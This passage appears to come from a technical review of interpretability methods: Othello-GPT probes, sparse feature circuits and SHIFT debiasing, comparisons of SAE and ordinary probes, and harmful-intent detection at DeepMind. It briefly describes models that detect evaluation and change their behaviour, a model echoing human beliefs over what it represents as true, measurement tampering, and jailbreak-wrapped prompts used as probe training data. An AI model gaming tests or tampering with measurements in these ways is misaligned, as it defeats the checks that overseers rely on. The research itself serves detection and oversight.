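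Ownership is harder to compute because discs flip. Updating the board after every move could take 60 sequential steps, but the model has only eight layers. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) traced one case in which attention combined a board computed earlier with the latest change, though it does not claim to explain the model in general.

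Much of the evidence from individual neurons suggests that Othello-GPT uses many local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron from earlier work that roughly follows one such rule: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 both hold discs, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. To look for such rules automatically, Singh and colleagues fitted small decision trees that predict a neuron's activation from the state of the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

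Singh and colleagues then tested the rules by ablation. For a given square, they removed the neurons linked to one pattern that makes a move there legal, such as a particular diagonal. On the 48 squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7 per cent of positions with that pattern, compared with 0.76 per cent of control positions, where a different pattern made the same move legal. The effect was quite specific, but in most positions the move kept much of its probability. The researchers conclude that they are missing other mechanisms, and they cite work on circuits that pass along changes of ownership and do not fit their rules. "Many local rules" therefore describes a substantial part of the model, but perhaps not all of it.

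The model also does not always need to compute the board before it finds legal moves. In the second half of a game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the board in these late positions still worked, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 for the unedited model. They suggest that several circuits contribute to the same prediction.

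### Five conditions on a failed probe

A failed probe shows that one kind of classifier, trained on certain data, could not predict one set of labels from activations at one layer and one set of token positions. Changing any of these can change the result.

| Condition | Check | Result in Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Study what individual neurons respond to, then redefine the concept to match | "Mine or yours" raised linear accuracy from about 75 to 99.6 per cent |
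| Layer | Probe every layer | Fixed colours failed at all of them |
| Token position | Fit separate probes at different positions | Using only odd moves was enough to fix the probe |
| Probe class | Try a nonlinear probe, with an untrained network as a control | Errors fell from 20.4 to 1.7 per cent at the best layers |
| Data | Add examples until accuracy levels off, then test on a different kind of text or game | More games with both players' turns would leave the XOR problem in place |

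Li and colleagues had already probed every layer and tried a nonlinear probe, with an untrained network as a control. The nonlinear result showed that the model represented the board, but not whether the representation was nonlinear or the labels were badly chosen. Training separate linear probes for odd and even moves would have answered that, even if nobody had thought of the labels "mine" and "yours".

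The type of probe also affects what a successful probe reveals. Ordinary linear probes describe the board with 192 separate directions, three for each square. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that learns one vector for each square, one for each label, and a rule for combining them. It reached 99 per cent accuracy with 58 per cent as many parameters as the linear probes, and they could recover the linear probes from it. The linear probes' directions were usable but did not show the structure that the squares share.

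The games used to train the model matter as well as those used to train the probe. On a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games, Li and colleagues' best nonlinear probe still got 9.4 per cent of squares wrong. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a later finding that this version can predict a move after one opening but not after another, although both lead to the same board. A probe result from one set of openings might not hold for another.

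### Why a new label needs an intervention

A researcher who keeps changing the labels will eventually find some that work. If each of 20 meaningless labels independently has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. Testing on fresh data removes such flukes, but not labels that really can be decoded from the model yet play no part in its output. For example, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that even a one-layer model encoded the Othello board linearly, but only deeper models used it to make predictions.

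Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, produced a starker example by training the same kind of model on a variant of Othello in which trapped discs never flip. Every game fills the same checkerboard in a different order, so a disc's colour depends only on its square. Linear probes for "mine or theirs" were perfect, even on an untrained network. Brodjian and colleagues then edited the model along the probe's directions and scored the result from −1, where the predictions match the original board, to +1, where they match the edited one. The edits scored +0.82 in standard Othello but −0.95 in the variant, where they had almost no effect. The model could predict legal moves in the variant without representing colour separately from the square.

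However, an edit can fail because of the layer or the method used. In standard Othello, edits at a single layer worked best after the fourth and fifth layers and failed from the sixth onward, even though the board is still easy to decode there. In another variant without flips, the legal moves do depend on colour, yet edits along the probe's directions failed. Brodjian and colleagues got a score of +0.86 there by training a network to produce a whole activation from a board, using data from a single point in the game. The model could therefore respond to a change of colour, but the probe's directions had not produced one.

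In standard Othello, linear probes could read the "mine or yours" labels, and linear edits to the activations changed the model's legal moves as the rules require. Some newer labels have passed only the probing test. In November 2026, Cao and colleagues reported that linear probes can separate legal moves from three kinds of rule violation, such as playing on an occupied square. They did not test whether pushing the activations towards a violation would make the model play an illegal move, which they left to future work.

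## Gender in an occupation classifier, where labelled data could not separate the causes

In the BERT and Othello-GPT experiments, researchers could label the concept they wanted to study separately from other concepts. But when two concepts coincide throughout the labelled data, no probe trained on those data can separate them. Suppose a classifier is trained to distinguish nurses from professors, and in its training data every nurse is a woman and every professor is a man. Let h₁ be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and let h₂ be 1 for a nurse and 0 for a professor. Every training example is (1, 1) or (0, 0), so a probe that reads only h₁ and a probe that reads only h₂ both classify every example correctly. Given a male nurse, (0, 1), the first predicts "professor" and the second predicts "nurse".

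Erasure has the same problem. LEACE computes its edit from the activations and the labels. The gender and profession labels are identical here, so erasing gender also erases profession.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem by finding the features a classifier relied on and having a person decide which were relevant to the task. Their experiment, first released in 2024, is probably the best-known argument that circuits can do something probes cannot.

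### Features and errors as nodes

The nodes of a sparse feature circuit are SAE features. To these Marks and colleagues add ε, the part of an activation h that the SAE fails to reconstruct:

h = D·z + d + ε

The right-hand side equals h exactly, so substituting it for h leaves the model's output unchanged. They can then treat each feature's activation, and each error term ε, as a separate part of the model. Keeping the errors as nodes shows how much of a behaviour depends on information the SAEs failed to capture. In the SAEs they trained for Pythia-70M, a small open language model, the errors made up 1 to 17 per cent of the variance, depending on the component.

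To measure how much a node matters, they use activation patching. Take the clean prompt "The teacher" and the patch prompt "The teachers", and let m be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". If a is the node's activation, its indirect effect is

IE = m(clean run with a set to a_patch) − m(clean run)

To avoid a separate run for every feature, attribution patching estimates the effect from the gradient ∇ₐm, the rate at which m changes with a:

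IE ≈ ∇ₐm(a_clean) · (a_patch − a_clean)

Integrated gradients, the slower method that Marks and colleagues used for their main results, copes better with nonlinear responses because it averages the gradient over N = 10 points between the two values:

IE ≈ (1/N) · Σ ∇ₐm(α·a_clean + (1 − α)·a_patch) · (a_patch − a_clean), for α = 0, 0.1, …, 0.9

In the XOR toy at (1, 1), attribution patching misses the effect of changing a from 1 to 0 because it takes the gradient only at a = 1. Integrated gradients takes the gradient at a = 0, 0.1, …, 0.9, where it is always −1, and multiplies by (0 − 1) to get the correct effect, 1. In Pythia, attribution patching was accurate for most nodes but underestimated effects in the first MLP block and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients did much better.

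The circuit consists of the nodes whose average effect exceeds a threshold. A similar calculation selects the connections between them.

### Subject and verb

Marks and colleagues first tested the method on subject–verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, a model should prefer "does" to "do". They measured faithfulness by setting every node outside the circuit C to its average value:

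faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here M is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every node is set to its average. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model.

In Pythia-70M, about 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour, while circuits built from neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half of it. In the larger Gemma-2-2B, the figures were about 500 nodes and 50,000 neurons. These counts exclude the first third of the circuit, where features respond to particular words that may not recur in the test sentences. Ablating a few of the circuits' nodes eliminated the model's performance on the task, whereas neuron circuits required ablating hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

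The comparison with neurons is not entirely fair, because a neuron is a single number and an error node is a vector. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes from the residual stream, performance dropped severely, and adding more features could not fully restore it. Removing only the attention and MLP error nodes did less damage. The small circuits therefore depend partly on information that nobody has interpreted.

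The circuits they examined by hand were also much less complete. For sentences like the one about the athlete, they chose an 86-node circuit in Pythia with a faithfulness of 0.21, which means it explains about a fifth of the behaviour. The circuit still makes sense as an algorithm. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the end of the intervening clause and help carry that information to that point, and a last group promotes the matching verb.

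### Removing gender from the classifier

For the main application, Marks and colleagues used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled by profession and gender. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses. Their test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

The classifier was a linear probe on the model's second-to-last layer, applied to the average activation over all the words in a biography. The Pythia version had mostly learned gender. On the balanced test set, its answers matched the person's gender 87.4 per cent of the time and their profession only 61.9 per cent.

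They then applied a procedure called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming):

1. Estimate each SAE feature's effect on the classifier's accuracy, using the biased training data, and keep the features with the largest effects.
2. Have a person inspect each of these features and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant ones by setting them to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the probe on the same biased data.

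In Pythia, the first step left 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant. One of these 55 was active on female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words like "husband" and "née". They kept a feature that was active on "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse). In Gemma, they rejected 43 of 46 features. Retraining the probe on biased labels can still work because the ablation leaves little information about gender for it to learn from.

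The table gives percentage accuracy on the balanced set. The gender figure would ideally be 50. "Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession.

| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
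| SHIFT, without retraining | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Ablate random features | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Ablate neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Ablate features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
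| Train on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. In Gemma, ablation alone removed the classifier's dependence on gender but also damaged the classifier, and retraining repaired the damage.

Random ablation is a weak control because a randomly chosen SAE feature is rarely active. The neuron result is stronger evidence, because the neuron method used the balanced labels and still did worse than SHIFT. Marks and colleagues explain that the neurons with the most influence on gender were also useful for profession. People could not have sorted the neurons by hand anyway, since human raters gave the classifier's most important neurons an average interpretability of 36.0 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 81.5 for its most important features.

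In Pythia, choosing features by human judgement also worked at least as well as choosing them with the balanced labels. This is less impressive than it sounds, because each method picked 55 features from the same 67, so their selections must have shared at least 43.

The concept bottleneck is the most serious competitor to SHIFT in the table. It trains a probe only on how similar a biography's activation is to those of 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure". It also needs no labels that separate gender from profession. In Gemma, it beat SHIFT only when SHIFT was used without retraining.

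SHIFT requires a score for each feature but not the connections between features, so the experiment supports attribution more than it supports circuits. Attribution may not always be the best way to choose features, however. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) compared it with correlation in Gemma-2-9B, and each worked better for some kinds of bias.

### Deleting the words instead

A later forum post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, argues that the task was too easy to validate the method. Of the 55 features that Marks and colleagues removed from Pythia, 10 belonged to the embedding, the vector for each token before any layer has processed it. Ablating only those 10 gave 85.6 per cent accuracy on profession, close to the 88.5 per cent from ablating all 55. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84 per cent accuracy overall and 58.5 per cent on the worst group.

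If the classifier's bias comes mostly from individual words, one can delete those words. The post's experiment removed pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained a new probe on the biased data. At layer 1 of Pythia, the probe reached 93.7 per cent accuracy on profession overall and 89.2 per cent for the worst group, slightly better than SHIFT with retraining.

At layer 4, where Marks and colleagues had placed their probe, deletion reached only 86.5 per cent, possibly because first names remained in the text and later layers inferred gender from them. Deletion therefore matched SHIFT only at a different layer, and a researcher without balanced data would have had no test score to guide that choice. But the post also reports that for another model, a probe on the averaged embeddings alone reached 92.7 per cent after deletion, so the task needs none of the language model's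 layers and is a poor test of a method for analysing them.

SHIFT removed gender, but perhaps only because it amounted to deleting gendered words, in which case it could fail wherever deletion fails. The 84 per cent from the 45 later features is weak evidence against this, since many features in the circuit just detect gendered pronouns or names. According to the post, follow-up studies found promising results on more complex datasets, though still in fairly artificial settings.

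### What if nobody has the right data?

Marks responded to the deletion result during a discussion of work by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in which SAEs had done worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful intent. He granted that the task had been easier than expected, and said he was now less confident that SHIFT would work on harder ones. But he still found it impressive in principle that SHIFT can remove a known unwanted correlation without labelled data that isolate the unwanted concept. Marks attributes only about 35 per cent of interpretability's expected value to finding problems nobody anticipated, and most of the rest to "enabling oversight of cognition, despite not having data that isolates that cognition".

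Word deletion also needed no separate gender labels, since it used only the biased labels and a list of words. The lack of isolating data therefore gives SHIFT no advantage over deletion in this experiment. SHIFT could have an advantage where the unwanted concept is not tied to particular words.

Data that could separate gender from occupation were also available. Marks and colleagues had a balanced dataset and held it back for the test. This is a reasonable way to simulate a lack of such data, but it doesn't show that the lack is common. Anyone could also have created male examples by changing "she" to "he" in some of the nurses' biographies.

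SHIFT itself used unlabelled text in which gender and profession vary independently. Marks and colleagues trained Pythia's SAEs on a large general collection of text and interpreted the features using examples from general text too. Marks had set out the wider argument in 2024 in *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers*, where a commenter suggested that much of the method's success depended on this extra text. Marks replied that the biased biographies would probably have been enough to interpret the features, since some of them respond only to female pronouns. Those biographies could not strictly rule out a feature for female pronouns that refer to nurses. He thought this hypothesis a bit crazy, but accepted that similar ones might be harder to dismiss in larger models with subtler behaviour.

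In the later discussion, another commenter asked Marks whether he expected the problem to arise in practice. The commenter thought it wouldn't if researchers put as much effort into creating the missing data as they would otherwise put into interpretability. This objection seems right for biographies. It also seems right for many cases where each class comes from a different source, because someone can usually collect both from the same one.

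Marks's harder example is a model whose answers match what people already believe instead of what the model represents as true. The two kinds of answer differ only on questions that people get wrong. Researchers can create some suitable data by asking non-experts to judge the model's replies to questions that experts can answer. That might be enough, but nobody could use labels to confirm it on questions that experts can't answer either.

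Extra testing can also fail when models can detect signs of being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, a case Santos-Grueiro (2026) analyses. Different hypotheses about such a model's alignment can then predict exactly the same behaviour in the tests, so running more of them would not distinguish between the hypotheses. How often real models meet these conditions is an empirical question.

There are probably cases in which the right data cannot be obtained, but SHIFT may not work in them either. In *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers*, Marks predicts that SHIFT's inspection step would "completely fail" on the example about truth. An inspector would have to distinguish a feature for "true" from a feature for "true according to smart humans" by looking at statements on which each is active. The two features differ on statements that smart humans misjudge, and the inspector would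 probably misjudge those too.

SHIFT is more promising where people cannot label outputs reliably but can still recognise when a model produces them for the wrong reason. Marks's best candidate was measurement tampering. Suppose a classifier is meant to report whether a valuable object is still in a vault, but has learned to report whether the cameras show it there. Once someone has tampered with the cameras, labels based on the footage are wrong. But a person inspecting the classifier's features might still notice that its answer always depends on the cameras. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has built a benchmark for this problem in which only some examples have trustworthy labels. Marks proposed the benchmark as a test for the field of interpretability, and worried that tools that failed it would struggle to be useful elsewhere.

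## A comparison of sparse autoencoders and ordinary probes on 113 tasks

SHIFT used SAE features to repair one classifier on one task. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues pointed out in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that, at the start of 2025, most evidence that SAEs were useful came from similar detailed studies of single examples, with baselines of varying quality. They wanted a broader test on a task with practical uses, and chose probing.

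The researchers did not expect probes on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features to outperform ordinary probes when clean data were plentiful, because an SAE loses some of the information in the activation. But if SAE features correspond to concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should need fewer examples and be less prone to learning the wrong pattern. These advantages could outweigh the lost information when training data are scarce, imbalanced, mislabelled or unlike the test data.

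The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no tasks. Some are simple, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. Others are hard, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether the second half of a text follows logically from the first. Each probe used the activation at the text's last token. The main model was Gemma-2-9B, studied at layer 20, where ordinary probes did best. The SAEs came from Google's public Gemma Scope collection and had about 16,000, 131,000 and a million features.

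### How the probes competed

To build an SAE probe, Kantamneni and colleagues first picked the features that differed most between the two classes. Let zⱼᵢ be the activation of feature i on training text j, and let T₁ and T₀ be the sets of positive and negative training texts. The score of feature i is the gap between its two averages:

dᵢ = | (1/|T₁|)·Σ zⱼᵢ (over j in T₁) − (1/|T₀|)·Σ zⱼᵢ (over j in T₀) |

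They kept the k features with the highest scores and fitted a linear probe only to those, using k = 16 for interpretability and k = 128 for performance. The score favours features with large activations. A feature that has activation 4 on 80 per cent of positive texts and 10 per cent of negative ones scores 3.2 − 0.4 = 2.8, while a perfect detector that always has activation 1 on positive texts and 0 on negative ones scores only 1. With k = 128, the perfect detector would probably still be selected.

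Five ordinary methods worked on the raw activation:

- logistic regression, the standard linear probe
- logistic regression on the activation's principal components, the directions along which activations vary most
- nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small MLP

The comparison used a test called the "quiver of arrows", in which each arrow is a method available to a researcher. The researcher picks the method with the highest AUC on validation data, then measures its AUC on separate test data. The researcher does this with and without SAE probes in the quiver to see whether adding them raises the test AUC. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on validation and 0.89 on the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. Without SAE probes, the researcher picks logistic regression and gets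 0.89. With them, the researcher picks the SAE probe and gets 0.87, so adding SAE probes lowers the test AUC by 0.02.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a forum post about the study, reports that SAE probes at first seemed to beat ordinary probes on some very noisy datasets. The researchers had been comparing the best test score from each kind of probe. When they chose by validation score instead, they could not reliably tell in advance when the SAE probe would be better, so the earlier wins were probably luck.

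The design also had small biases both for and against SAEs. Adding several SAE probes at once put SAEs at a disadvantage, because it raised the chance that one would score best on validation by luck and then do worse on the test set. So did using a layer chosen because it suited the baselines. But the researchers also used some test results to choose which SAEs and values of k to include, which favored SAEs.

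### No overall gain in any condition

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Comparison | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | Quiver with and without SAEs | Slight loss from adding SAEs |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver with and without SAEs | No gain |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 per cent positive examples | Quiver with and without SAEs | No gain |
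| Label noise | 0 to 50 per cent of training labels flipped | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | SAE probe worse |
| Covariate shift | Altered test texts for 8 tasks | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | SAE probe worse |

In standard conditions, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks. Adding SAE probes changed nothing on the other 99, so the average effect was bound to be small. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore also compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probes had a lower average score in every condition. The quiver method, which picks the probe with the best validation score, does not work under label noise or covariate shift because the validation data no longer resemble the test data.

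In the harder conditions, SAE probes ranked first on validation data for up to 40 tasks, partly because many methods had perfect validation scores when there were very few examples, and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAEs. On Llama-3.1-8B, at layer 16, SAE probes again gave no overall advantage with normal, scarce, imbalanced or mislabelled data, although their advantage on a few tasks was larger than on any task in Gemma. Across eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, probing improved slightly with newer designs, but the trend was not statistically significant.

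The most informative failure occurred under covariate shift. In one task, a single SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64. They then translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. An attribution graph that labelled this feature "living room" would be misleading, and English examples alone would not reveal the mistake.

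The other possible explanation was that SAE probes also relied on irrelevant features. To test this, the researchers had a language model rank eight features by relevance on three of the tasks, then dropped the lowest-ranked ones. This raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, much less than the shift had lowered it, and did not help on the third. The ranking was also unreliable. For "living room", the language model ranked a feature described as scientific equipment last, but that feature had the highest AUC of the eight on the French texts.

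### Finding faults in the data

Accuracy aside, SAE probes are attractive because people can look up what their features respond to. Kantamneni and colleagues found two faulty datasets this way.

One dataset contains texts labelled as written by a person or by ChatGPT. A single feature distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The researchers checked the last character of each text and found that AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and human texts in a space. The other dataset, CoLA, contains sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature seemed to detect ungrammatical text. Many of the sentences it classified differently from the labels, such as "He will can go", were in fact ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25 per cent of the labels.

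Ordinary probes could have found both faults. The researchers ran the logistic regression probe for the ChatGPT task over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and it too gave punctuation the highest scores. Among the CoLA sentences labelled grammatical, those that logistic regression most confidently classified as ungrammatical were also mostly mislabelled.

When the probes were trained on CoLA's faulty labels, the single SAE feature classified the mislabelled sentences most accurately, followed by a 128-feature SAE probe, with logistic regression well behind. But a probe that reproduced the original labels perfectly would get all of these sentences wrong, so the test favours probes that fit those labels badly. Across all the corrected labels, the three had about the same accuracy.

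The researchers still thought interpretation was the best current case for SAEs, which made it much easier because Neuronpedia, a public website, already had descriptions of their features. They also expected their logistic regression trick to fail when the irrelevant cue was only the second or third strongest, since an ordinary probe has one direction while an SAE probe splits into many features.

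### Pooling across tokens

Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a dataset about bioweapons. Their SAE probes used each feature's highest activation across all tokens in the text. Their baseline did the same with each coordinate of the raw activation. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this works poorly for raw activations, probably because a single coordinate has no particular meaning.

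On a random sample of their own datasets, SAE probes limited to the last token beat the baselines 2.2 per cent of the time. Pooling SAE features over all tokens raised this to 19.6 per cent. The researchers then gave the baselines a way to use all the tokens too, by training a probe that learns which tokens to attend to:

score = Σₜ aₜ·(xₜ·v), where a = softmax(x₁·q, x₂·q, …)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t. The learned vector q determines how much weight each token gets, v serves as the weights of an ordinary probe, and softmax turns the token scores into positive weights that add up to 1. With this baseline available, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7 per cent.

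Gallifant and colleagues had reported that SAE probes beat ordinary ones on safety-related datasets, but their baselines used only one token. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) argues that such results need not contradict the 113-task study, because the experiments differ in their features, classifiers and baselines as well as in pooling. It cautions against attributing the whole difference to pooling.

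Baselines have since become stronger. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reuses 12 of the datasets, on which the study's logistic regression had a median AUC of 0.944. Probes with newer ways of combining tokens reached about 0.97. A different linear probe in the same comparison reached only 0.814, so the strength of a linear baseline depends on how researchers build the probe.

### Would a perfect SAE have won?

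The 113-task study tested how well a probe learns to detect a concept that someone has already named and labelled, using activations at one layer. It did not trace outputs or change activations, so it offers no direct evidence about circuits. A commenter on the forum post argued that even an ideal SAE, with no reconstruction error and exactly one feature for each of the model's own concepts, might have done worse than ordinary probes, though it would be extremely valuable for circuit analysis.

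The commenter gave three reasons. The model might represent a concept with a few features at some other layer but not at layer 20. It might not represent some concepts, possibly including logical entailment, linearly at any layer. And some concepts might be combinations of more features than a sparse probe may use. In all three cases, an ordinary probe can still combine many weak signals from the raw activation, while a sparse probe is limited to k features. The study partly supports the third reason, since performance on almost every dataset kept rising as k increased. Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledge that a dictionary of the "true" features might offer only a mild advantage.

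The commenter considered the fixed layer unfair even as a test of probing, and suggested letting every method compete at several layers. Someone from the study replied that a big difference would be surprising but possible, and that the fixed layer does somewhat favour ordinary probes, "so fair point". They conceded that the results were "not very important" for discovering features without labels, and added that SAEs might capture the model's own concepts rather than the ones people want, which would make them much less useful in practice.

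An experiment with artificial data suggests that the choice of layer is not the whole explanation. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations in 768 dimensions by adding up feature directions from a known set of 16,384. The data have no layers, and every concept is linear by construction. Ordinary probes reached an F1 score (which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. The comparison favored the probes, because they learned from labels while each SAE feature had to serve as a detector by itself. Still, SAEs can lose to probes even when the data have exactly the structure that SAEs assume.

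### Known and unknown concepts

In June 2025, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) accepted the negative results but disputed what followed from them. They argue in *Position* that SAEs may be second-best for acting on known concepts but are powerful tools for discovering unknown ones. In the 113 tasks, the researcher supplies the concept, for example by asking whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The same is true of the harmful-intent task on which Smith and colleagues found that SAEs did worse than ordinary probes. In discovery, the researcher is looking for the concept, as when someone asks which properties of a headline make people click on it. "Unknown" means only that the researcher could not have named the answer beforehand. Surprise is a familiar concept, but the researcher may not have known that it attracts clicks.

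Their main positive example outside language-model internals is a method the same five researchers published in 2025. It trains an SAE on numerical representations of headlines, picks the features that best predict clicks, and has a language model describe each one. It produced more hypotheses that passed statistical tests than methods such as topic modelling or asking a language model directly, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. However, the result is about how readers respond to headlines and doesn't test whether a model uses the features in its computation.

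Peng and colleagues also explain why an unreliable feature does less harm in discovery. A feature that misses half of all surprising headlines is a poor detector of surprise, but it can still suggest surprise as a hypothesis for a researcher to check directly. They do not rule out SAEs for known concepts, and cite increasingly positive results there, especially where cost matters.

The distinction fits the 113 detection tasks well but the faulty datasets less well, because finding out that a classifier relies on full stops is a discovery in this sense, and logistic regression also revealed it. The argument also depends on the dictionary containing the concept someone needs to discover. Checking a hypothesis can expose a bad feature but can't reveal a concept that the SAE has no feature for.

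### How many true features does an SAE find?

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. Some features were thousands of times more common than others, as in real models. They trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 features and the same average number active as in the artificial data, and checked whether each SAE had learned a direction close to each true one.

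All four SAEs explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all from among the most common. In this experiment, the most common 7 to 9 per cent of features account for 50 to 59 per cent of all feature occurrences, so an SAE can explain much of the variance while missing almost every rare feature. This is a problem for discovery because the rare concepts may be the ones nobody has thought of.

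The fourth type, TopK, allows a fixed number of active features for each activation. It recovered 43 per cent, and 99.9 per cent when all the features were equally common, a condition in which another type found 3 of the 3,200. TopK also did better on the more structured data of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. So the low figures do not apply to SAEs in general, even in this artificial setting. But the Llama replication of the 113-task study also used a TopK SAE, and it did not beat ordinary probes.

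Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with versions that stayed partly random. One version fixed the feature directions at random values. Another let the directions change but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or above. A third fixed the encoder, which determines what activates each feature, at random values. The table gives results for one type of SAE at layer 12. The probing columns give accuracy, where guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

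| Version | Explained variance | Probing, 1 feature | Probing, 5 features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Directions near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The features also looked meaningful. A language model wrote descriptions of the features, and a second model used them to predict which texts would activate each one. The predictions were 90 per cent accurate for the trained SAE and 88 per cent accurate for the version with directions near their random starting points.

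Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, but this overstates how well the baselines did. Across models, layers and baseline versions, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-feature probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The version with fixed directions came closest on probing, and the version whose directions stayed near their starting values came closest on editing, but neither was close on both.

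The baselines are also less random than they sound, because each one trains everything it does not fix or restrict. Even under a cosine limit of 0.8, a direction can still consist of 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times any unit vector at right angles to it. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, that is enough to reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with almost any real feature.

The baselines show that a respectable score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will correlate with any given label by chance. Likewise, an SAE probe could have beaten the ordinary probes on the 113 tasks even if its features were not units of the model's computation. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They did not test transcoders,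 which supply the features in many attribution graphs, and do not claim that transcoders would show the same gaps.

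## Harmful-intent detection at Google DeepMind and the dispute over its result

While Kantamneni and colleagues were working on their 113 tasks, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared SAE probes with ordinary ones on one task, detecting users who ask for help in causing harm. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both projects, so the two were not fully independent. The DeepMind team had spent much of 2024 developing SAEs and had released the Gemma Scope collection. In March 2025 it announced that the SAE probes had performed worse than the ordinary ones and that it would make SAE research a lower priority.

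Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues could not check directly whether SAEs had found the model's true features, so they looked for a downstream task to test them on, meaning one that people can describe without mentioning interpretability. They reasoned that SAEs should already do well on some easier task if they were ever going to help with something as hard as catching a deceptive model. They chose harmful-intent detection partly because they expected SAEs to have an advantage there.

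### Disguised prompts

The label depends on the request, not the model's reply, so a harmful prompt counts as harmful even if it tricks the model into answering. For training, the researchers took harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, they wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, which are texts meant to stop a model from refusing. They also put harmful-sounding text into harmless tasks, such as counting the words in it, so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting alarming words.

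The out-of-distribution (OOD) prompts came from other collections, including one of harmless requests that sound toxic, and had disguises that did not appear in training. Where the jailbreaks varied in strength, the researchers used the weaker ones for training. They had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 OOD examples.

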